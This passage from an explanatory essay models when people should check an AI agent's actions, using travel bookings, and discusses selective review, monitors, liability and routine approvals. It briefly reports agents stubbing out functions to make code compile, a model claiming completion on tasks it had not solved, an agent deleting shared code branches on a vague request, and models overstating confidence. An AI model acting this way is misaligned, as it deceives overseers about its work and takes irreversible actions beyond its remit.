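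The traveller's best choice therefore depends on which of three regions the agent's error rate falls in:

- below 0.42%, let the agent book without a check;
- between 0.42% and 31%, let the agent book, and check;
- above 31%, book by hand.

The middle region is wide because the check is good. With a catch rate of 20%, the region shrinks to error rates between 1.7% and 8.3%. With a catch rate below about 5%, it disappears, and the traveller should trust the agent completely if its error rate is below 7% and otherwise not use it.

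Near the upper limit, the estimate of ten minutes per repair is probably too low, because it assumes the agent gets the booking right on the second attempt. An agent that is wrong nearly a third of the time may well fail again. If every repair means booking by hand, which takes 45 minutes, the upper limit falls to about 26%.

The time saved by delegating also depends on how long checking takes relative to doing the work. If checking the hotel took 42 minutes, the traveller would save nothing by delegating and checking, even with a perfect agent. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, distinguishes between kinds of work on the same basis. A tool that extracts fields from documents can save time even if somebody reviews everything it produces, because reviewing a field is much quicker than finding it. In work that consists mostly of judgement, checking takes nearly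 as long as deciding, so full review uses up the time saved.

Longer tasks may need several checks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should stop for confirmation. More stops are worthwhile when each step is less reliable, and if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right, the best schedule has a stop at nearly every step.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find the same three regions in a more general model, in which a worker chooses how much of a job to delegate to an AI and how hard to check the result. They call the regions pure delegation, verified delegation and manual work. In their basic model, a worker's gain or loss is proportional to the share of the work delegated, so it is always best to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in how well a worker can check may therefore move them abruptly from doing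 all of the work to delegating all of it.

### Choosing how long to look

Real checkers can also decide how thorough to be. Suppose the traveller could spend ten minutes comparing the booking with the hotel's own website, and would then catch 95% of errors instead of 80%. For the nonrefundable room and an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, the ten-minute check prevents 11.2 minutes of trouble on average, a net gain of 1.2 minutes. The two-minute check is better, with a net gain of 7.4 minutes.

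The right comparison is between the extra eight minutes and the extra errors they catch. Those eight minutes pay only if

q × (0.95 − 0.80) × 590 > 8

that is, if the agent is wrong more than 9% of the time. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of this form for chains of AI agents, where a check costs computing rather than a person's time. Its checks catch only errors passed on from an earlier stage, so even a perfect one has limited value if most errors arise afterwards. Likewise, a traveller who approves the right hotel can't prevent an agent from entering the wrong date when it makes the booking.

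If the traveller can stop at any moment, the choice becomes continuous. Lijo models it with the mathematics of search, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute catches fewer errors than the one before, because a growing share of them has already come to light. The best moment to stop is when another minute of looking saves exactly one minute of trouble. This gives a checking time of

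V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, it isn't worth looking at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten and a missed error costs 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
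| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |

As long as the agent makes enough errors to need checking, a better agent makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through (last column), because the checker checks less. Fewer errors get through only when the agent's error rate falls below the threshold, where checking stops altogether.

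Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate saves the same amount of time, about 11.5 minutes here, until the rate reaches the threshold. If the stakes are high enough to justify checking even at 99.9% accuracy, improving an agent from 99% to 99.9% saves as much time as improving it from 90% to 99%, even though the latter looks like a far bigger improvement.

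When checking is worthwhile, making errors easier to find lets fewer through. If a better screen halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the number of missed errors would also halve. For an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, the best checking time would fall slightly too, from 4.3 to 3.9 minutes.

The earlier two-minute check, with its 80% catch rate, corresponds to a κ of about 1.24 minutes. If the traveller can choose how long to look, the break-even error rate for the nonrefundable room is 1.24/590, or 0.21%, half the 0.42% for the fixed check. As a fixed check gets shorter, v/s falls towards κ, and its break-even rate falls towards q†. If the agent is wrong 0.3% of the time, a 26-second check is therefore worthwhile, though a two-minute check is not.

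That glance would save the traveller a net five seconds per booking, and in practice probably nothing. Someone interrupted by an approval request needs a moment to open the screen and remember what they asked for. They can't catch errors in that time, so the real threshold is probably above q†.

### The price of trusting an agent too much

This all assumes that the checker knows the agent's error rate. In Lijo's example, a checker who thinks the agent is wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, spends 0.8 minutes checking each booking instead of 12.3. Including repairs, this saves about 12 minutes per booking, but it lets through 85 errors per 1,000 bookings instead of 8.5. The extra errors add about 46 minutes per booking, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

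More generally, if both the true and the believed error rates are above the threshold, underestimating the error rate by a factor of m costs

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per booking. The formula also works for someone who trusts the agent too little. A person who thinks an agent is wrong ten times as often as it really is loses about seven minutes per booking by checking too long. Too much trust is therefore almost five times as expensive as too little.

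The loss is smaller when the agent makes few errors. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time but its user thinks the rate is 0.2%, the user skips the check and loses an average of 2.5 minutes per booking.

These exact figures depend on several assumptions:

- a booking contains at most one error that matters;
- the chance of finding an error follows the exponential formula;
- a repaired booking is sound;
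- there are no false alarms;
- the checker counts the whole cost of a missed error, including what it costs other people;
- the checker decides beforehand how long to look.

Lijo examined what happens when some of the assumptions fail. With other detection curves, checking time no longer grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of missed errors changes as the agent improves. If the checker stops as soon as they find an error, the share of bookings with a missed error rises slightly, from 0.60% for an agent that is wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

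The result about trust is more general because it holds for any detection curve. Someone who underestimates the error rate checks no longer than someone who knows it, and catches no more errors. This still requires the other assumptions, including that the checker sensibly weighs the time spent checking against the harm from missed errors. People don't always do so. Most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command the company planted, and no plausible weighing of time against harm explains approving it.

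### What AI reviewers did

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers because a researcher can set the true error rate and tell the reviewer any rate. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Each brief had either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

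When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At a stated error rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and at 10% and above, all reviews did. The average amount of checking rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the model predicts, but no individual review followed the predicted pattern.

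This policy was slightly wasteful. With a single lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors, because it was good at choosing which line to check. Lijo estimates that at a 5% error rate, one lookup would have beaten both extremes, but only by about four minutes per brief.

When 30% of the briefs were wrong but the reviewer's instructions gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Trusting the 3% rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of trouble. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

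The experiment gives no direct evidence about people. It tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs, so the model may simply have done the arithmetic. It also failed differently from the people in earlier studies. The model missed errors only when it didn't look up a line that exposed them, whereas some of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied had the evidence of a defect on their screens and still didn't recognise it. Knowing the true error rate may therefore help people catch only some of the errors they miss.

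### The proof needed to stop checking

A traveller who wants to drop a check needs evidence that the agent's error rate is below the threshold. A run of correct bookings provides some. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k independent bookings are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a threshold, the run must be long enough that an agent at the threshold would produce it less than 5% of the time. That takes about

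3 / threshold

bookings in a row without an error. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, the exact number is 352.

For the two-minute check, the requirement is 23 error-free bookings for the refundable room and 706 for the nonrefundable room. Someone who makes ten nonrefundable bookings a year would need about 70 years to reach 706. A travel agency or the agent's provider could collect the evidence much faster by pooling bookings from many customers. One error raises the requirement from about 3 divided by the threshold to about 4.7 divided by the threshold, or roughly 1,120 bookings for the nonrefundable room.

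Each of these bookings needs a proper audit, because an error that nobody notices looks like a success. If each audit takes ten minutes, auditing all 706 bookings takes nearly 118 hours. The agency saves two minutes on each later booking, so it needs about 3,500 more bookings to recover that time, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

The traveller's ordinary two-minute checks can serve as audits for deciding whether to keep making them, but not for showing that the agent is safe. They miss some errors, so a run without a find shows only that qs, the rate at which the checks find errors, is low. That rate also determines whether the checks are worth making. About 880 ordinary checks in a row without a find are enough to show that this particular check isn't worth making for the nonrefundable room, and that the traveller should improve it or drop it. The number is the same for a careful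 checker and a careless one, provided each one's catch rate stays constant.

The belief in a 3% error rate in Lijo's experiment was false, but an audit gave a better basis for trusting Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that normally wrote the drafts. It made no natural errors in 140 briefs, and at the experiment's costs, about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to justify dropping a full check. In a separate comparison, Haiku's work had no errors for Sonnet to correct, and having Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

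A clean record also goes out of date, because it applies to a particular model, with its instructions and tools, making one kind of booking. If an agency makes 200 nonrefundable bookings every three months and its provider replaces the model just as often, it will never reach 706 bookings with the same agent. Even without an update, a hotel website may change its layout or cancellation terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing agents repeatedly over time, because their reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions drift from those of the original test. It also finds that newer models have improved little in consistency.

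Rare, very large losses are a more serious difficulty. The break-even formula uses the average loss from a missed error, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Suppose 99 in 100 wrong bookings waste 30 minutes each, but the hundredth is like the $31,000 sponsorship that Heyneman's agent agreed to, which is equivalent to 62,000 minutes at $30 an hour. The average loss is then about 650 minutes, and the break-even error rate falls from 12.5% to 0.39%. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time would make an error of that size only about once in 5,000 bookings. A traveller who stopped checking after 23 correct bookings would not have learned from them that such an error was possible.

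### Whose costs count

The missed-error cost in these formulas includes everyone's losses from an error, but people deciding whether to check often count only their own. Suppose a missed error means 30 minutes of unpleasant phone calls for a travel agency employee, while the agency and its customer lose 600 minutes in all. Her break-even error rate is 12.5% if she counts only her own loss and 0.42% if she counts everyone's. If the AI agent is wrong 2% of the time, she saves time by skipping the check, but the others lose far more than she saves.

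If a missed error harms the reviewer less than spending ten minutes on the repair would, checking isn't worth her while at any error rate, because she is better off not finding the errors.

Huang and colleagues build their theory on this conflict. In one of their numerical settings, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and an AI 65% of the time. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who bears only 30% of the worker's effort. If doing a task takes 2.5 units of effort and checking is very hard for the worker, they will hand the task to the AI and not check the result. They lose 1.4 units from the lower success rate but save 2.5 units of effort, while the employer loses 2.6 units and saves only 0.75. Delegating without checking is therefore the better choice for the worker, and not a result of laziness or of misjudging the AI.

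A better AI can make this worse. In that setting, someone who needs only one unit of effort per task would do it by hand, because delegating would be as bad for them as 1.4 units of effort. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating is only as bad as 0.7 units, so they switch. The employer then gets correct work 70% of the time instead of 75%.

Huang and colleagues also illustrate the model with data from one clinician who read 38 sets of chest images. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case but got 39.5% of the cases completely right, down from 44.7% without it. The difference is two cases, so it may be due to chance, and it doesn't show why the clinician did worse.

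Employers can change workers' incentives to check. When Huang and colleagues moved part of the employer's reward for success to the worker, results improved for some workers and got worse for others. Paying directly for checking made more workers check and reduced the range of cases in which AI lowered the quality of their work. But the employer has to be able to observe real checking. If an agency paid employees for each approval screen they opened, they would probably open many screens without necessarily checking them.

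Some experimental evidence suggests that people rely on AI less when they have something to lose. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately, but they were still less willing to admit that they didn't know than people without AI. They were answering questions rather than approving bookings, but the finding fits the idea that people are more careful when they bear the consequences of an error.

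The same conflict exists between companies and their customers. The provider in the earlier example limits its liability to $20 when its agent books a wrong $600 room. At $30 an hour, its share of the loss is worth 40 minutes and the whole loss 1,200. If one of its employees could make the two-minute check, the break-even error rate would be 8.3% counting only the provider's loss, and 0.21% counting the customer's loss too. If the agent were wrong 2% of the time, the provider would therefore have no financial reason to check, even though checking would be well worth it once the customer's loss was counted.

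*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes this argument for the whole economy. In the model, each firm pays the full cost of its checking but bears only part of the losses its agents cause. The smaller its share of the losses, the less it checks, and a firm that bears none doesn't check at all. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use without paying. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careful firms may lose business to cheaper, careless ones.

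Liability changes this by making the firm pay for more of the loss. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm spends more on checking as its liability and the number of agents it runs increase, and less as its agents more reliably do what people want. If the provider in the hotel case had to refund the full $600, it would have the same reason to check as the traveller. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete increasingly by guaranteeing results, much as Wenrix already covers the bills airlines send travel agencies for its software's mistakes.

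Such guarantees are possible only if someone can estimate the risk. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, so that insurers can set prices. They concede that private insurers may not be able to cover the largest losses. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much firms check or how a given liability rule would change how much they check.

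More checking doesn't always benefit society. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work to their own goals. If all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and the agents' useful work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. People can end up no better off, but in the model they do gain if firms shift a little money from additional AI capacity to verification. The result applies only loosely to ordinary mistakes, such as booking a trip to the wrong city, because Pinter's agents pursue the wrong goals.

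Who the law holds liable also matters, because the provider designs the approval screen, and that design determines how long an error takes to find. If the traveller bears the loss after approving, the provider has little reason to spend money on showing the word "Florida" more clearly.

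## Checking only some of an agent's actions

When every booking has the same error rate, and checks, repairs and missed errors take the same time for each, the best policy is to check all bookings or none, but a travel agency's bookings differ. Suppose its AI agent makes 1,000 bookings, 200 of them nonrefundable, and gets 2% of each kind wrong. As before, a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a repair takes ten minutes. A missed error takes up 600 minutes for a nonrefundable room and 30 for a refundable one. Checking all 1,000 bookings takes 2,000 minutes and saves 2,144, a net gain of 144 minutes. Checking only the nonrefundable ones takes 400 minutes and saves 1,888, a net gain of 1,488.

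This is selective review, in which a rule decides which actions go to a person.

### The procedure and its weak points

Software scores each action the agent proposes. Actions that score above a threshold wait for a person to check them, and the rest go ahead. Somebody then audits a random sample of those that went ahead. Ideally, the score would be the time a check is expected to save, qs(c − R), and the threshold would be the checking time, v. But nobody knows the error rate of a single booking, so the score has to be based on indirect signals.

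Some systems use one threshold for approving an action automatically and another for rejecting it. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), software approves payments with a low fraud score, blocks those with a high one, and sends the rest to a person. A travel agency could likewise return a booking with plainly wrong dates to the AI agent without having an employee check it.

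Risk scoring fails when a wrong booking looks ordinary, because the booking gets a low score and nobody checks it. People may also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a language model played three reviewers and judged 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe.

The line between actions that people check and actions they don't can be wrong because a line that worked well on last month's bookings was partly fitted to chance patterns in them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore requires a firm to choose the line on one set of cases, test it on another, and not relax it after seeing the errors in the test. If no line meets the firm's requirements, the system shouldn't run without human checks.

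A reviewer who gets too many cases may miss more dangerous actions. In a simulation, Turan assumed a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result depends on the assumed fatigue, and Turan didn't measure how fast real reviewers tire. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that load, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

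A good score also helps the reviewer notice errors, because people overlook common errors less often than rare ones. If 12 of the 100 bookings in her queue are wrong, rather than 20 of 1,000, errors are six times as common.

The audit is needed because the errors a reviewer finds in her queue show nothing about the bookings that never reached it. To estimate how many of those are wrong, the agency has to pick some at random, with a known probability, and examine them thoroughly. Small audits are easily misleading. Suppose 900 bookings went ahead, 16 of them wrong, and the agency audits each with a probability of 5%. The chance that the audit includes none of the 16 is

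0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44

so nearly half of such audits would find nothing. At ten minutes per booking, the audit would take about seven and a half hours.

Rare errors also make it hard to measure how reliably a checker catches them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a set of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. An agency would have to combine audit results from many months to measure the rate reliably.

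Using AI for some of the auditing can reduce the cost. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing whether an error rate is acceptable, in which an AI judges some items and people check its judgment only where that is worth the cost. In their simulations, the method cost up to 39% less than using only AI or only people, whichever was cheaper. It depends on knowing the AI's own errors, so people must first label a sample that the AI has also judged.

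### What to base the score on

The *amount at stake* and *reversibility* help estimate what a missed error would cost. Both are easy to read from the price and the cancellation terms, and a confused agent can't distort them much if the software takes them from the hotel's own record. They work best together, because a mistake in a $900 refundable booking can cost less than one in a $200 nonrefundable booking. Reversibility can also expire, so a room with free cancellation until Thursday is worth checking on Wednesday. But neither indicates how likely a booking is to be wrong, so a rule based on them keeps sending an employee the same expensive flight to check, even though the agent books it correctly every week.

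*Departure from the request* is closer to what the traveller cares about. *STARS* (2026) distinguishes the risk of what a tool can do from the risk of using it for a particular request. A tool that cancels bookings can do the same things whether the traveller asked to cancel a trip or only asked about the cancellation terms, but using it is far riskier in the second case.

This signal is weak when the request is vague. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incidents, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The deletion didn't contradict the request, but Anthropic's automated checker is meant to block such an action because the request was vague and the deletion couldn't be undone. A vague request followed by an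 irreversible action should therefore get a high score, which would also have covered "a hotel in Naples".

The *agent's own confidence* is attractive because it estimates the error rate of each booking directly. It works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 20 wrong:

| Kind of booking | Bookings | Wrong | Agent's stated confidence |
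|---|---|---|---|
| One hotel clearly fits | 800 | 4 | 99.9% |
| The agent has noticed a difficulty | 100 | 4 | 98% |
| The town's name fits two places, and the agent hasn't noticed | 100 | 12 | 99.9% |

If the agency checks every booking with a confidence below 99%, an employee spends 200 minutes on the second group and sees four of the 20 errors. The 12 bookings in the wrong town go through unchecked. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the ambiguous bookings have the same score as the 800 easy ones, so any threshold that includes them sends all 1,000 bookings to the employee. If the agent had detected the ambiguity and given those 100 bookings a confidence of 88%, the agency could have checked them first, and the employee would have seen 12 errors in the same 200 minutes.

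If an agent overstated its confidence by the same amount every time, the agency could correct for it by raising the confidence level below which it checks a booking. That doesn't work if the agent is equally confident in right and wrong bookings, and real agents come fairly close to that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether finished solutions to 100 hard programming tasks were correct. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own solutions an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, but only 22% were correct. A correct solution got a higher estimate than an incorrect one 58% of the time for GPT-5.2 Codex and 51% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models succeed more often, but they aren't necessarily better at spotting their failures.

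Incentives can make a model's stated confidence less informative. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model answering maths questions overstated its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when asked directly, and by 19.2 points in a game in which it gained from being trusted. The gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. A provider that rewards its agent for finishing bookings without asking the customer could unintentionally produce a similar effect.

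*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence can help to rank cases but can't be read as a probability until somebody has recalibrated it against actual results. Until then, an agency shouldn't take "99%" to mean one error in 100.

A second model's verdict helps when the two models make different mistakes. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 payments, and a payment went to a person if the agent disagreed with a conventional fraud classifier whose confidence was fairly high. This rule sent two payments to people, and the agent was wrong about both. But it was also wrong about 19 of the other 58, where the classifier either agreed with it or had too little confidence to trigger the rule. Several models can also be wrong together. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success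 before work began, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A second model that checks an agent's actions may give different verdicts on the same action. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reruns test cases to find any that its automated checker allows six times and blocks four times. It treats such a case as a sign that the checker's instructions are too vague.

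### What a better signal is worth

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI company Scale AI, measured how much human review different agents need to reach the same standard. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned a verdict and its confidence. Verdicts below a line would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

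(share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Each system's cutoff was chosen using half of the cases and tested on the other half. A system passed only if there was 95% confidence that the arrangement was right at least 76% of the time.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the cases used to choose the lines and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was better at being unsure in the right places. The published figures imply that about 84% of its accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives

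0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

Both systems ended up well above 76%, partly because Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points higher when they chose the lines. A line can also fall only between confidence values that a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values, and the only line that met the target sent every case to a clinician. For the same reason, Qwen 3.7 Plus needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax M3 (61.9% against 33.9%), though they were equally accurate and Qwen had the better signal. Comparisons at a single target are therefore rough, including the one between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5.

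The 0.90 in the formula is the study's assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, as no clinician reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still pass if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. Because reviewers were assumed to be 90% accurate and the accepted verdicts were never more than 90% correct, a hospital couldn't have reached 95% however many cases it sent for review. A travel agency that wants 995 correct bookings in 1,000 similarly needs accurate reviewers as well as a well-chosen cutoff for review.

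### Showing the reviewer where to look

A reviewer can use a score to choose which cases to open, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them. A simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, suggests that showing reviewers what is wrong may save more time than choosing cases for them. In SNAP, human caseworkers make many of the errors and AI would help find them, but reviewers also have to decide where to look, as they do when checking AI agents. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits, starting at 5% of the total. A state can lower its rate by having an experienced employee check cases before the money goes out, but it can't check every detail of every case.

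Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to direct these checks:

- *Risk scores.* A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. The reviewer searches certain parts of the file, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes, and the search has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
- *AI flags.* A language model reads every file and points out specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The reviewer spends five minutes on each flag. The model flags 80% of the errors that the file could reveal, 80% of its flags are real, and reviewers correct 80% of the real ones.
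- *Both.* Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above 6%. Risk scores alone brought 25 below 6%, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, reviewing with risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as reviewing with both.

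Nobody has shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well. Chohlas-Wood assumed all the detection and correction rates, and left out the cost of building the software. The advantage shrinks under other assumptions but doesn't disappear. If ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, risk scores alone would cost 2.8 times as much as the combination. Even if the scores identified exactly which cases contained an error, using them alone would cost three times as much, because reviewers would have to find the error in the file. Likewise, "hotel in the USA, flight to Italy" should be more useful to a travel agency employee than "high risk".

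Relying on the flags alone failed in eight jurisdictions because a language model can't flag information that isn't in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. It also can't flag a traveller's unstated wish to be near a particular beach.

The simulation was possible because states already audit SNAP cases at random. Every month, they sample households, re-examine their files and interview them again. These audits are far more thorough than a ten-minute search, so they can reveal errors that routine checks would miss.

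### Checks that run before a person looks

Software can catch some errors without a person. Before the agent starts, the software can turn the request into a list, such as "Naples, Italy; 12 to 14 June; two adults; under $300 a night", and then compare it with the hotel's booking record before payment. This check takes almost no time, isn't affected by fatigue, and catches any wrong date unless the list itself is wrong. But if the list contains only "Naples", a hotel in Naples, Florida, would pass, so the traveller should confirm the list first, much as AP2 has users sign a restatement of their request.

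Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that three kinds of control could have addressed most of the errors: fixing requirements at the start, having independent judges read the evidence the agents ignored, and rechecking the agents' beliefs against the outside world. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a deviation but no response removed the error. A mismatch in the booking fields should therefore block the payment, not just add a warning to a log.

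It makes sense to start with the checks that use the fewest resources. At Cursor, lists of permitted commands and closed environments that contain any damage handle most actions, and a second model examines only a small share. A person would then review the cases that software can't settle.

The second model should try to find faults. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct, the share of failed solutions that they confidently passed fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being right. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. Looking for bugs cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. With GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered all the estimates but didn't separate good work from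 bad any better.

### What a strong test suite makes possible

Software can have a much more powerful automatic check, a suite of tests that run the program and compare its behaviour with what it should do. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how far this can reduce human checking. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, and consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. It took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. (Bun belongs to Anthropic, and Sumner works there.)

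Nobody could have read more than a million new lines in that time. Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks and are written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days. Most of the remaining time went on getting it to work. The agents first had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. When the full tests first ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. On 14 May, the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

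Sumner still had a lot to do. When the agents were told to get the code to compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed that they were also writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Changing one instruction could prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files, so it is a much better use of a supervisor's time than approving each change.

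An outside test is also much better evidence than an agent's report that it has finished. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks.

A travel request doesn't come with a test suite like Bun's. Before the rewrite began, programmers had spent years writing tests for what Bun should do, and the old program was available for comparison. A traveller writes one sentence and often finds out what they wanted only when they see what they got. Bun's agents could also fail a test thousands of times without harming anyone, but an agent can't book a nonrefundable room to see whether the traveller likes it. Software can check the country, dates and price, but only the traveller can judge whether this is the right weekend to go to Naples.

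### Whether to drop routine approvals

Security specialists spent much of 2026 arguing about whether people should still approve agents' routine actions. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports that Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, considers a human in the loop too slow for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Scale is another argument for ending routine approval, and TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) points out that companies will soon run agents by the thousands. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* adds that people defer to machines, and that a firm has already failed if its safety depends on somebody spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. It recommends that people audit the rules agents follow instead of individual transactions.

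Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that agents can't be secure without human authorisation that others can verify. ISACA's *RSA 2026* describes an emerging model in which agents must get a person's cryptographic signature for any high-risk operation, such as a financial transfer or access to sensitive data. It also reports a poll in which 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. That is a serious problem for replacing approvals with monitoring, which helps only if someone can stop the agent in time.

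The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest, since both support human review of high-stakes actions. The security leaders in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) want human oversight for high-risk actions, and limited permissions, monitoring and audit trails for agents generally. Anthropic replaced most of its coding agent's permission requests with an automated checker, but calls the checker "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The two sides disagree about which actions count as routine. If every financial transfer is high-risk, a user has to approve even the purchase of a $12 cable, and will soon approve requests without reading them.

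Saving time is a weak reason to check only some actions of an agent that books travel, because a hotel booking can usually wait two minutes for approval, unlike the response to a network attack. People's limited attention is a much stronger reason. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so requiring approval for every small purchase would probably add little protection and make people less careful with the expensive ones.

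A firm that drops routine approvals loses the evidence they provided, and its reviewers lose practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests keeping some decisions for people to make themselves. A travel agency can do that and also audit the bookings that nobody approved. An individual traveller makes too few bookings for a meaningful audit. Without published error rates, that traveller has good reason to keep reviewing nonrefundable rooms before the agent books them.

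## Making mistakes cheaper instead of checking for them

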